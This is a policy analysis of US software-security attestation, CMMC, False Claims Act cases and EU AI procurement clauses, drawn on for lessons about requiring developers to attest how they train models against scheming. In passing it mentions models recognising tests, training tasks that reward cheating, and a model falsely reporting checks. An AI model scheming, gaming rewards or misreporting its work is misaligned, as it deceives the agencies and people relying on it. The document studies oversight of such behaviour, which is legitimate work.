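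A weak statute could also limit what agencies may require. The Ninth Circuit read the three wage laws as a reason to deny the President power to set a higher wage, on the principle that a specific law prevails over a general one. The dissent replied that those laws set only a minimum. If Congress required only record keeping, developers could similarly argue that it had ruled out stronger conditions. Congress could prevent that dispute by adding a sentence that allows agencies to demand more.

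Until Congress acts, the safest approach is for an agency to adopt a condition that covers only the model it is buying, for a particular use, after public comment. The agency should explain why its own tests are not enough and consider less restrictive alternatives. It should also ask for records or the repair of faulty training tasks before it asks a developer to teach a model any set of principles. The condition can cover the model's whole training history, including the pretrained network it was built on. Commercial models built on the same network would then change too, even though the agency would claim no power over them.

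## What did the secure-software purchasing rules achieve?

Between September 2022 and January 2026, OMB required federal agencies to get a signed statement from the makers of most commercial software they used. Each company promised that it followed certain security practices when it wrote and assembled the product. This is the closest US precedent for a purchasing condition on AI training, because the same companies sold the same software to everyone else. The scheme turned a technical standard into a form that an executive could sign. But nobody has published evidence that it made software safer, and OMB withdrew it before the government had started checking the statements centrally.

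### From a breach to a standard

In 2020 SolarWinds, a Texas software company, unknowingly sent its customers an update that contained malicious code. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, had broken into the systems SolarWinds used to build its software. Thousands of customers, including several federal agencies, installed the update. Testing the finished product offered little protection, because the code lay dormant for up to two weeks and checked for signs that security researchers were watching it. Tests of an AI model have much the same weakness if the model can recognise them.

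President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (White House, 2021), on May 12, 2021. In it, he faulted commercial software developers for a lack of transparency and weak controls against tampering, and told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines with help from industry. In a passage that NIST quotes in its guidance, the order calls for criteria to judge developers' practices as well as their software.

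NIST had already published the first version of its Secure Software Development Framework in April 2020, before anyone discovered the breach. It issued a revised version on February 3, 2022, and guidance for agencies a day later, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *CISA Self-Attestation Form Brings Clarity to Pending Secure Software Requirements*. The framework lists tasks, such as separating and protecting each environment in which a company develops software.

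Seven months later, OMB based a purchasing rule on the framework. *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), or M-22-18, allowed agencies to use covered software only if its producer attested to following the practices. The rule covered products ranging from operating systems to cloud services if the company developed them or released a major new version after September 14, 2022.

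Agencies were supposed to collect the statements for critical software by June 2023 and for other software by September. On June 9, two days before the first deadline, OMB's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (2023), or M-23-16, postponed both deadlines. Agencies still had no approved standard form for the statements. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and OMB released one on March 11, 2024, according to CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024). The new deadlines fell in June and September 2024, more than three years after Biden's order.

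### What an executive signed

On the form in CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), the signer states that, "to the best of my knowledge", the company "presently makes consistent use" of four groups of practices. These are securing the environments where it develops and builds software, making a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy, keeping records of where its code came from, and using automated tools or similar processes to look for security flaws.

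The chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company had to sign the statement. It covered future versions of the product until the company told agencies that it had stopped following the practices. A wilfully false statement could be a crime, separate from the civil penalties for false claims.

CISA eased the terms as it revised the form. In earlier versions, the chief executive or chief operating officer had to sign, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*. JD Supra's *CISA Opens Repository for Submission of Software Security Attestation Forms* reports that the final form required records of the code's origin only "to the greatest extent feasible", and that the signature covered only code the producer had developed itself.

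These qualifications are what made the form signable. No chief executive knows what happens on every server, but one can honestly say that the company makes a good-faith effort. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, shows how a requirement changed on its way to the signature:

- **The order.** Biden asked for multi-factor authentication "across the enterprise", meaning the whole company.
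- **The standard.** CISA's form links the practice to two tasks in NIST's framework, PO.5.1 on protecting development environments and PO.5.2 on securing the computers that developers use.
- **The form.** Item 1(c) commits the company to enforcing multi-factor authentication in the environments "relevant to developing and building software", in a way that "minimizes security risk".
- **The signature.** An executive attests to item 1(c) along with everything else on the list, by signing once.

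Suppose a company has 40 build servers, and two old ones don't support multi-factor authentication. The head of security tells the chief executive that these two are isolated from the internet and pose little risk. The chief executive could plausibly sign, and the agency would receive a name and a date but never learn about the two servers.

### If a company could not sign

By default, agencies relied on a company's own signed statement. The company could instead submit an assessment by an approved outside assessor, and agencies could require one for critical products.

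A company that did not follow all the required practices could also list the ones it had missed, explain how it limited the resulting risks, and submit a plan for adopting them. Under M-23-16, the agency could keep using the software only if it found these documents satisfactory and asked OMB for an extension. Otherwise it had to stop using the product. This was a severe penalty for the vendor, but it would also have hurt an agency that relied on the product, for example as its email system.

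M-23-16 also exempted free, publicly available products such as web browsers, because their users cannot negotiate. Agencies did not need statements from companies whose code was only a component of another product. Instead, the maker of the final product had to attest to how it managed the risks of such components.

### A plan to check the signatures

CISA opened an online repository for the self-attestation forms on March 18, 2024. One of its officials described the rollout as "crawl, walk, run", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA seeks feedback on final common form for secure software self-attestation* (2024). OMB had said in 2022 that the FAR Council planned to propose a rule on a uniform form, but agencies began asking for forms in June 2024 without such a rule, as JD Supra's *Policy Patches* reports. Some agencies wrote their own instructions, including the Department of Commerce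 in *Procurement Memorandum 2024-08* (2024).

Biden tried to add checks on January 16, 2025, four days before he left office. His Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), conceded that some providers committed to security practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities". He wanted the acquisition regulations to require companies to submit evidence with their attestations. CISA would have checked that every form was complete and continuously checked a sample of the attestations against the evidence. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would have published the results by company and product version, and could have referred failures to the Attorney General.

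President Trump removed all of this on June 6, 2025, through Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, but kept NIST's work on updating the framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) notes that many of the efforts in Biden's January order had never started. It also says Trump's order removed the attestation requirement for contractors. That overstates the change, because Trump left the 2021 order alone and OMB's memos still required the basic form. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* pointed out that Biden had been adding to a process the government had not yet fully implemented.

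### What agencies do now

OMB ended the uniform requirement on January 23, 2026, when Russell Vought rescinded both earlier memos in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05). He called their processes "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that they "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and ignored insecure hardware.

Each agency must still keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware, and must now set its own security requirements based on risk. It may keep using CISA's form, and may also write contracts that require a company to supply, on request, a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components). Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes this as a move away from a standard government-wide approach. One agency could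 therefore require the old form while another asks different questions and a third asks for nothing. There appears to be no public count of how many agencies have kept the form.

### What the records show

The number of forms that companies signed is also unknown. CISA's catalogue entry for the *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)* marks the repository as non-public. OMB had promised that by June 2024 it would start counting how many products at each agency fell short. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) introduced new measures of agencies' progress. OMB does not appear to have published results from either the count or the new measures.

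The best evidence on compliance comes from the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The DoD's FY 2024 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025), which found that Pentagon officials did not consistently collect the statements. In October 2024, after both deadlines had passed, the Pentagon's technology office had no complete inventory of the software that needed a form and no estimate of when it would collect the missing forms. The public version of the report blacks out how many forms the office had collected.

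Evidence about companies is much weaker. *Assessing the Response (or Lack Thereof) to the Secure Software Attestation Form* (Mistry, 2024) reports a conference poll of just over 100 security professionals, taken a month before the June 2024 deadline. In the poll, fewer than one in five affected companies were ready, and 65 percent of respondents had never heard of the 2021 order. Mistry works for Lineaje, the software security company that ran the poll, and people at one conference are a poor sample of federal suppliers. The poll also can't show whether companies improved afterwards.

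CISA estimated that each form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, including time spent gathering information. At that rate, 10,000 forms would occupy about 17 people for a year, which is little for an industry of this size. There is no public estimate of what companies spent on changing their practices or on lawyers to decide whether they could sign.

No published study appears to compare breaches or security flaws in software with and without a signed form.

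### Did it spread good practice?

Supporters can make a reasonable case for the rules without outcome data. Companies usually build one product for all their customers, so a better-protected build system helps a hospital as much as a federal agency. A security team can also argue more convincingly for a bigger budget when an executive has to sign the form. OMB encouraged statements that covered a company's whole range of products, so a company could prepare one and send it to every agency.

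Critics can point to the three-hour estimate, which suggests that many companies would describe what they already did. ReversingLabs, a security company with its own products to sell, argued that the form let developers sidestep stronger measures and would miss tampering like that in the SolarWinds attack. This criticism is partly fair, because the form asked companies to keep intruders out of their build systems but not to check the finished product for code that nobody at the company had written.

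Vought was right to call the scheme unproven, but the government had given up its best chance of getting proof. OMB never published the figures it had promised to collect, and Trump cancelled the sample checks seven months before Vought's complaint.

More evidence, especially from the Pentagon, supports the view that the scheme mostly produced paperwork. Even so, it probably led to some cheap, well-understood improvements. A company that had put off multi-factor authentication, for example, would have found it easier to switch it on than to explain its absence to several agencies.

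### Lessons for a rule on training

OMB could write M-22-18 quickly because NIST had already described the practices, and many careful companies already followed them. Nothing comparable exists for training against scheming. In 2024 NIST published a companion to its framework that covers AI models, but it mainly addresses security problems such as tampered training data and stolen weights. If OMB now asked developers to attest to "secure training against scheming", an executive would have no agreed list of tasks to check before signing.

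A signed form would work better for some training practices than for others. The statement "No grader scored the model's written reasoning, apart from the exceptions listed" resembles the item on multi-factor authentication, because engineers can confirm it. "We searched for training tasks that reward cheating" is closer to the promise of a good-faith effort, because a developer could sign it after searching ten tasks or ten million.

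Collecting the statements should be far easier than it was for software. The Pentagon struggled partly because it didn't know what software it had, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. But a rule on training should not copy M-23-16's exemption for components. Under that exemption, an agency that bought a case-management system containing a frontier model would have collected a form from the system's maker but not from the company that trained the model.

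The scheme was also easy to undo. The first working deadline came more than three years after Biden's order, and OMB withdrew the requirement 19 months later. OMB needed only a new memo because the rule on a uniform form, planned since 2022, had never become part of the acquisition regulations. Repealing a regulation would normally have taken much longer.

A practice can outlast the rule that prompted it if it takes little effort to continue. A company that has set up multi-factor authentication has no reason to remove it because OMB changed its policy. But a developer whose data filter delays every new model by a month would have a strong reason to drop the filter as soon as the rule ended. An executive memo may therefore be enough to establish record keeping, but a practice that is burdensome every time needs a regulation or statute that requires it.

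## What happens when a contractor's security promise is false?

Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false promise about its security can owe the government three times the loss, plus a penalty for each invoice. The government usually learns about the false promise from an employee. The Pentagon planned to check many of these promises through outside inspections under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), but it suspended that stage in July 2026 and again relies mainly on companies' own statements. An agency that asked an AI developer to attest to how it trained a model would also be relying mainly on the developer's own statement.

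### A rule that nobody checked

Defence contractors often hold information that is sensitive but not classified, such as drawings of aircraft parts. A standard clause in Pentagon contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires them to protect it by following NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to meet these requirements.

For years the Pentagon mostly accepted contractors' security promises without checking them. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) found deficiencies at the nine contractors it assessed, including weak passwords and missing multi-factor authentication. Nine companies are too few to estimate a failure rate for the 12,075 contractors with contracts of at least $1 million. More worryingly, the audit found that contracting offices had no process for checking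 a company's security before or after an award, and did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information.

In late 2020 the Pentagon began requiring contractors to report a security score, which they still calculated themselves. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, down to a minimum of −203. A later audit by the DoD Office of Inspector General again blamed security gaps on contracting officers who had not verified compliance.

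### Three levels of proof

CMMC was meant to fix this by changing what a company must do to prove that it meets the security requirements, while leaving the requirements themselves mostly unchanged. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels, based on how sensitive the information is.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a contract | 15 | The company, every year |
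| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The company or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | The same 110 plus 24 more | Pentagon assessors, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. This gives the government a recent signed statement to rely on if the company's security later falls short.

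The Pentagon began the first phase on November 10, 2025, with self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. The second phase, due on November 10, 2026, would have required outside assessments for many Level 2 contracts. Level 3 assessments were to follow in November 2027.

### Why the second phase stopped

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase and set up a task force to review the whole scheme. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that more than 100,000 companies needed outside assessments and only around 100 assessors could provide them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. Her comparison somewhat overstates the shortage because the 100 are firms, and GAO counted 633 certified individual assessors in December 2025.

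Progress was still slow. PreVeil, a company that sells security products to contractors, reports about 1,600 Level 2 certifications by June 2026, or 1.6 percent of the 100,000 companies Davies had in mind. Yet ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* estimates that assessors had capacity for 1,496 assessments in one month and used 8 percent of it. ISI, which also sells compliance help, blames companies that were not ready. There may also have been too few assessors, since assessing all 100,000 companies would have taken about five and a half years even at full capacity.

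The Pentagon had expected an assessment to cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The Small Business Administration estimated that certification could cost a small firm up to $593,800, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). That estimate may include security work that companies were already required to finish by the 2017 deadline.

More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, replied in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, rejected the charge of bureaucracy, arguing that private firms run the system. It has an obvious interest in keeping outside assessments, but two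 industry surveys partly support the standard's defenders. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reports that contractors have become more confident about their security without becoming better able to prove it.

By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The suspension appears to have lasted past the planned November start date. The Department of War's page *About CMMC* confirms that the underlying security clause still binds contractors. The Pentagon enforces it through self-assessments and a limited number of government inspections.

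### What makes a broken promise a false claim

To win under the False Claims Act, the government must prove three things beyond a breach of contract, because a breach alone is not fraud. It must then show how much money the falsehood cost.

**Falsity.** A misleading half-truth can count as false, as an untrue signed statement clearly does. In Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016), a Massachusetts clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health programme, for counselling under codes that implied qualified staff, though many of the staff were unlicensed and unsupervised. The Supreme Court held that such a bill can be false because of what it leaves out.

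**Knowledge.** The company must have known its statement was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the risk. An honest mistake is not enough, but the government need not prove an intent to defraud. In United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu (2023), pharmacies had allegedly overstated their "usual and customary" prices to government health programmes. They argued that a reasonable company could have read the phrase their way. The Supreme Court unanimously held that knowledge depends on what the pharmacies themselves believed when they submitted the claims.

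The falsehood must be material, meaning that it has a natural tendency to influence payment. The Supreme Court called this standard "demanding" in Escobar. If the contract labels a requirement a condition of payment, that helps the government's case but does not prove materiality. If officials knew that a company was breaking the requirement and paid in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

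**Damages and penalties.** The company owes three times the government's loss, or as little as double if it reports itself promptly and cooperates. It also owes a penalty for each false claim, and each invoice can count as a false claim. In 2025 the penalty ranged from $14,308 to $28,619 per claim.

Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf. According to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, they file the complaint under seal, so that officials can investigate before the company learns of it, and receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. If the Justice Department declines to take over the case, the whistleblower can continue alone. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) reports a record 1,297 whistleblower suits in fiscal 2025 and more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments under the Act, across all industries.

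### One false score in dollars

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, had two Navy contracts worth about $680,000, according to 256 Today's *DOJ's Huntsville cybersecurity settlement sends message to defense contractors*. In October 2021 it reported a perfect cybersecurity score of 110. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) reports that government assessors gave it −170 in February 2024. The Justice Department alleged that LOGZONE knew it was not complying but billed the Navy anyway from May 2021 to March 2025.

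LOGZONE settled in June 2026 for $507,144 without admitting liability. DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026) notes that half of this, $253,572, was restitution, so the company paid double the agreed loss.

Losing at trial could have cost LOGZONE far more. Three times the same loss is $760,716. If LOGZONE had sent one invoice in each of those 47 months, penalties at the 2025 rates would have added between $672,476 and $1,345,093. The total would have been $1.4 million to $2.1 million, two to three times the contracts' value.

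The restitution was about 37 percent of the contracts' value, although none of the allegations concerned the logistics work. In such cases, the government argues that it paid for secure handling of its information as well as for the service. According to Hogan Lovells, the Justice Department reads the Act as not requiring the government to show that anyone stole the information.

### How the government found out

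Current or former employees started every case in the table below except LOGZONE. The "what was wrong" column gives the government's or the whistleblower's account, which most of the companies did not admit.

| Company and year | Promise | What was wrong | How it came to light | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | Its systems met the security terms of Pentagon and NASA contracts | It overstated its compliance | A former senior director of cybersecurity sued | $9 million |
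| MORSECORP, 2025 | A score of 104 | A consultant put the score at −142 | Its head of security sued | $4.6 million |
| Illumina, 2025 | The software in its gene sequencers met recognised security standards | It lacked an adequate programme for finding and fixing flaws | A former director sued | $9.8 million |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, 2025 | A campus-wide score of 98 | No such campus-wide system existed, and a laboratory lacked antivirus software | Two former members of the security team sued | $875,000 |
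| LOGZONE, 2026 | A score of 110 | Assessors gave it −170 | A government assessment | $507,144 |

MORSECORP's case shows how much an insider can contribute to enforcement. The consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was −142, but the company did not correct its reported score until June 2023, after a federal subpoena. By then its head of security, Kevin Berich, had sued the company and its chief executive, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. GSA Office of Inspector General's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* reports that he received $851,000, or 18.5 percent of the settlement.

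The Aerojet whistleblower's case took longer. He sued in 2015, the Justice Department declined to take over the case, and the company settled in 2022, on the second day of the trial.

Illumina's case is the closest parallel to a false promise about AI training, because it concerned how the company designed and maintained a product. ComplexDiscovery's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* describes how, for seven years, Illumina sold agencies sequencers with many security flaws. An agency could have used one every day without noticing the flaws.

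Other recent cases follow the same pattern. Hogan Lovells counts seven cybersecurity settlements in 2025 and finds that the Justice Department relied mainly on whistleblower suits. By contrast, Foley & Lardner's *DOJ's LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* traces the LOGZONE case entirely to a government audit. The LOGZONE settlement was also the first cybersecurity settlement reported in fiscal 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026), and came almost nine months into that fiscal year.

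These cases can't show how many false promises go unreported. The 2019 audit suggests there are many, and a company's false promise could go unnoticed for a long time if its security staff are loyal, frightened or absent.

### Who would know about a false statement on training?

Suppose a developer attests that no grader scored its model's written reasoning, but one team had used a grader for two weeks to penalise suspicious passages. The engineers who wrote the grader would know the statement was false, and safety researchers who rely on the reasoning as evidence might know too, but the executive who signed the statement might not.

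Most of the whistleblowers in the table worked in security, so they were well placed to know both what the company had promised and what it did. At an AI developer, that knowledge could easily be split between engineers who have never read the government contract and a contracts team that has never seen the grader, in which case nobody would realise there was anything to report.

This gap could also defeat a lawsuit. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit refused to let the government prove a company's knowledge by combining what several innocent employees each knew. The government would have to show that someone knew the statement was false, or that the company was reckless to sign it without asking the training team. An agency could make recklessness easier to prove by requiring the head of training to sign as well. It could also help potential whistleblowers by requiring the developer to show the statement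 to its engineers.

The reward may also matter less to employees of frontier developers, many of whom own shares that could be worth far more than Berich's $851,000 and might lose value in a scandal. The Act protects whistleblowers against retaliation, with reinstatement and double back pay, but that may do little to reassure a researcher who fears never working in the industry again. Some would speak up anyway because they think a scheming model is dangerous.

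### Does vague wording protect the company?

Vague wording protects a company less than it did before SuperValu, but it still helps. Suppose a developer promises "reasonable efforts" to avoid applying rewards to a model's written reasoning, and a manager writes in an email, "This isn't reasonable, but nobody will check." After SuperValu, the company could not defend itself with a more generous reading of the phrase that its lawyers came up with later. The email would be good evidence of what the manager believed.

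But the government must still prove that the promise was false. SuperValu addressed only the knowledge requirement, and a court could find that the efforts were reasonable even if the manager thought otherwise. Because there is no agreed standard for training against scheming, both sides would hire experts and the outcome would be hard to predict. An unqualified statement that no grader read the model's reasoning is much riskier to sign falsely, because one line of code can disprove it.

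Qualifying a promise with "to the best of my knowledge", as the software attestation form does, shifts attention to what the signer knew, but it doesn't excuse an executive who deliberately avoids asking.

### Would the "material" label be enough?

A court applying Escobar would weigh M-26-04's "material" label against how the government behaved. According to Hickok, the administration had imposed no penalties under the unbiased AI rules by late March 2026, so a developer accused of a false disclosure could reasonably argue that officials did not care about such disclosures.

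Contractors have made the same argument about cybersecurity. Aerojet said the government knew the company did not fully comply and gave it contracts anyway. A federal judge left the question to a jury because it was unclear whether Aerojet had disclosed everything, but the case settled before the jury reached a verdict.

The best evidence that a promise about training was material would be an agency decision that depended on it. An agency might pay more for a model with documented training, or give it access to a payment system only after reading the developer's statement. If the agency files the statement unread, a contract clause labeling the promise material will be weak evidence.

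### Would the penalties be large enough to matter?

Triple damages would be small when the price is almost zero, as in the $1 deals of 2025. The penalties per claim would matter more. If all 441 federal agencies had each paid one $1 invoice, and every invoice rested on a false statement, the penalties would total between $6.3 million and $12.6 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $12.6 million in under two hours.

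If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million under one of its 2025 agreements, and a court found that a false statement had made the model worthless to the Pentagon, the developer would owe $600 million. A court would probably find a much smaller loss if the model had worked well, since the Pentagon would have received most of what it paid for.

### Does the threat of liability backfire?

Companies that fear a lawsuit have reason to promise less, or to stop selling to the government. They can avoid liability for lying at no cost by telling the truth, but proving compliance costs money. Davies's criticism of CMMC was about that expense. She blamed compliance costs and the shortage of assessors for "actively forcing" new entrants and small businesses to opt out of Pentagon contracts, MeriTalk reports. Many contractors still seem to want the certificate. Most respondents to a survey by the security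 firm Redspin already had Level 2 certification or were still pursuing it after the pause, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

The financial threat is also smaller than it sounds. ComplexDiscovery counts nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal 2025, worth just over $52 million in total. That is less than 1 percent of what the government won under the Act that year.

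Frontier developers could still give up government contracts more easily than most defence contractors could, because they earn so little from the government. Their decision would probably depend on what an agency asks them to sign. No careful executive would sign "none of our training tasks rewards cheating", but the same executive could sign "we examined these 4,000 tasks and found 37 that rewarded cheating", because the company has done that work and can document it.

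Outside assessments overwhelmed CMMC, but they would be far more manageable for AI training because a few experienced assessors could visit every frontier developer in a year. The assessors would still need an agreed standard and access to training records.

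## What do European and British model clauses require?

The European Commission publishes two sets of model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. Both require the supplier to document how it developed the system, and the stricter set lets the buyer interview the supplier's staff and visit its premises. They cover training in more detail than GSA's clause. But the clauses are voluntary, and they work badly when the supplier is reselling a frontier model that another company trained. The main British documents leave training methods to developers.

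### From Amsterdam to the Commission

The European clauses began as Amsterdam's standard terms. According to NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, the city wanted to turn broad principles about trustworthy AI into obligations it could enforce against suppliers. NGI dates the work from late 2019, but Naves (2023), in *Drafting standard clauses for the procurement of AI*, dates it to 2018. The city asked suppliers for technical transparency, procedural transparency and explainability (Prinsen and Naves, 2023, *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems*). Procedural transparency is the most relevant to training because it concerns how the supplier built the system.

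In 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Drafters then combined Amsterdam's terms with the proposal's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. A group of public buyers supported by the Commission published the resulting clauses in September 2023. The group released an updated version in March 2025 to match the final Act, according to the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*.

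The clauses remain "entirely voluntary", according to *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, by the law firm Slaughter and May. They are also only a schedule to a larger contract, so the buyer has to write its own terms on matters such as acceptance and liability.

### What the two versions ask for

The European Commission's stricter version, *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), is for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Its light version, published in Finnish as *Mallisopimuslausekkeet muiden kuin suuririskisten tekoälyjärjestelmien julkisia hankintoja varten* (2025), is for other systems that could still harm people's health, safety or rights.

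| Subject | High-risk version | Light version | Does it concern how the model was made? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supplier must manage it suitably and hand it over on request, unless the contract exempts it | Same | Yes |
| Documentation | Development methods, training techniques and design choices | Same | Yes |
| Risk management | Supplier must find foreseeable risks and reduce them | Same | Partly: through design, where feasible |
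| Testing | Before delivery, against measures set in advance | Same | No |
| Quality management | Written procedures for design, development and data | None | Yes |
| Conformity assessment | Supplier checks that its development process matches its documents | None | Yes |
| Audit | Once a year or after a substantial modification | None, but supplier must prove compliance on request | Partly: it can cover development |
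| Substantial modifications | Updated documents and a new conformity assessment | Updated documents | Partly: if the supplier retrains the model |

The documentation duty comes closest to giving a buyer the information it would need about scheming. The supplier must describe its training techniques, its main design choices and "what the system is designed to optimise for". A buyer could reasonably expect the last of these to include the graders used in reinforcement learning, but a supplier could answer with just "accuracy and helpfulness".

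The article on record-keeping covers the logs that a system generates while people use it, but not the tasks and graders used to train it, so the article is less useful than its title suggests. An optional article can entitle the buyer to the source code, the data and an account of the development process, so that the buyer can explain a decision to the person it affects.

The duty to manage risks could cover scheming in some uses. For example, an applicant could lose money they are entitled to if a benefits office uses a model that falsely reports having checked their evidence. The supplier would have to reduce that risk through design as far as technically feasible, but the clauses let the supplier judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

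The audit right is the biggest difference from standard US commercial terms, which give an agency no right to visit the supplier's premises. Under the high-risk clauses, the supplier must give the buyer or an independent auditor all the information they require, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. An auditor could therefore ask an engineer whether any grader had scored the model's written reasoning. The buyer pays the auditor and, unless the audit finds a breach, the supplier's reasonable costs. The buyer may publish the audit's conclusions.

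Most offices that buy a chat assistant would use the light version of the clauses, because drafting emails is not a high-risk use. That version leaves out the right to an audit, the quality system and the conformity assessment. The buyer can still demand all the information needed to show that the supplier complies, but it has to rely on what the supplier sends.

### Who fills in the blanks?

Neither version names a training practice that a developer must adopt. The Commission left much of the detail for buyers to fill in through annexes. The annex on accuracy, for instance, contains only an instruction to describe the required levels.

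In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells calls the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "an empty shell". He expects most buyers to fill the gaps by citing industry standards or accepting what vendors propose, which would make the buyer a "rule-taker". He argues that the few buyers with the expertise to write good annexes could write good contracts without the model. He would prefer an independent authority to approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards they rely on.

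His criticism is persuasive for training practices, which few purchasing officers could describe. But the blanks also let an expert buyer add a requirement about training. Under both versions, the supplier must implement any safety measures the buyer lists in one annex before delivery of the system. A buyer could include a search for training tasks that reward cheating. An authority like the one Sanchez-Graells proposes could write that entry once for all buyers, though the authority might also slow down every purchase.

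### When the supplier did not train the model

Suppose a city buys an AI assistant from a local software firm that licenses a frontier model from an American developer. The clauses define the relevant data as everything used to develop the system, and a drafting note assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have "full access" to it. The firm has the city documents it used to tailor the assistant, but it has never seen the developer's pretraining data.

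Read literally, the contract would require the firm to ensure that this unseen data is representative and as free of errors as possible, and to hand it over if the city asked. No sensible firm would agree to that, so the parties could leave the underlying model out of the contract's description of the system, or exempt the developer's data from the handover. The firm could then sign, but the contract would no longer cover most of the training that determines whether the model schemes.

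The documentation annex deals with this arrangement more realistically. In it, the supplier describes any pre-trained system it took from someone else, how it changed that system and what licence it holds. The city would learn which model it was getting but little about how the developer trained it. The audit right has the same limit because it covers the supplier's premises, not the developer's.

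Buying directly from the developer would solve the access problem, but a single European city is unlikely to persuade a major provider to change its standard terms. Lawyers have at least begun to treat general-purpose models separately. The contract clauses that SCL (2024), a British society for technology lawyers, drafted around the AI Act include a separate section on these models.

According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, the AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A buyer can therefore focus its questions on the rewards and graders used in training.

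### Does anyone use the clauses?

There is little evidence that the clauses are in use. Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* calls them "battle-tested" and reports that private companies increasingly adopt them. But it names no contract that contains them, and it bases the claim about companies on a law firm's remark that they "can" adopt the clauses.

Slaughter and May are more cautious. They doubt that buyers can easily impose the light version, because suppliers would have to accept duties that the AI Act does not place on them. A signed contract with completed annexes, or a large vendor's written refusal, would be much better evidence than either opinion.

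### What a coffee contract says about training

EU law limits what a public buyer may add to these clauses. Under Article 67 of Directive 2014/24/EU, the criteria for choosing a supplier must be linked to the subject matter of the contract, meaning what the buyer is paying for. The article expressly allows criteria about the production process, even if that process leaves no trace in the finished product. Conditions on how a supplier performs the contract must also be linked to its subject matter in this way.

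The rule owes much to a 2012 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice. The Dutch province of North Holland had wanted a company to supply and run its coffee machines, and favoured products with the Max Havelaar fair-trade label. The Court accepted that a buyer may give credit for fair trade, even though it does not change the coffee itself. But it found that the province had broken the law by relying on particular labels without making clear that it would accept equivalents. The Court also rejected a vague requirement that bidders be socially responsible businesses.

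Like the fair-trade criterion, a requirement that no grader scored the supplied model's written reasoning concerns how the developer made the product, even though an official could not tell from the model's answers whether the developer had met it. The buyer should describe the practice and accept equivalents instead of insisting on one company's method or certificate.

A requirement covering every model the developer sells would probably fail. In a 2003 case, an Austrian authority buying electricity gave bidders credit for how much renewable power they could supply beyond the authority's own needs. The Court held that buyers may favour renewable power but rejected this criterion because it concerned electricity for other customers. The European Commission's *Concessions award criteria*, a fact sheet on contracts to run public services, treats a criterion about a company's general employment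 policy as illegal if it has no link to the contract. Conditions that reach beyond the purchase face a similar objection under US law.

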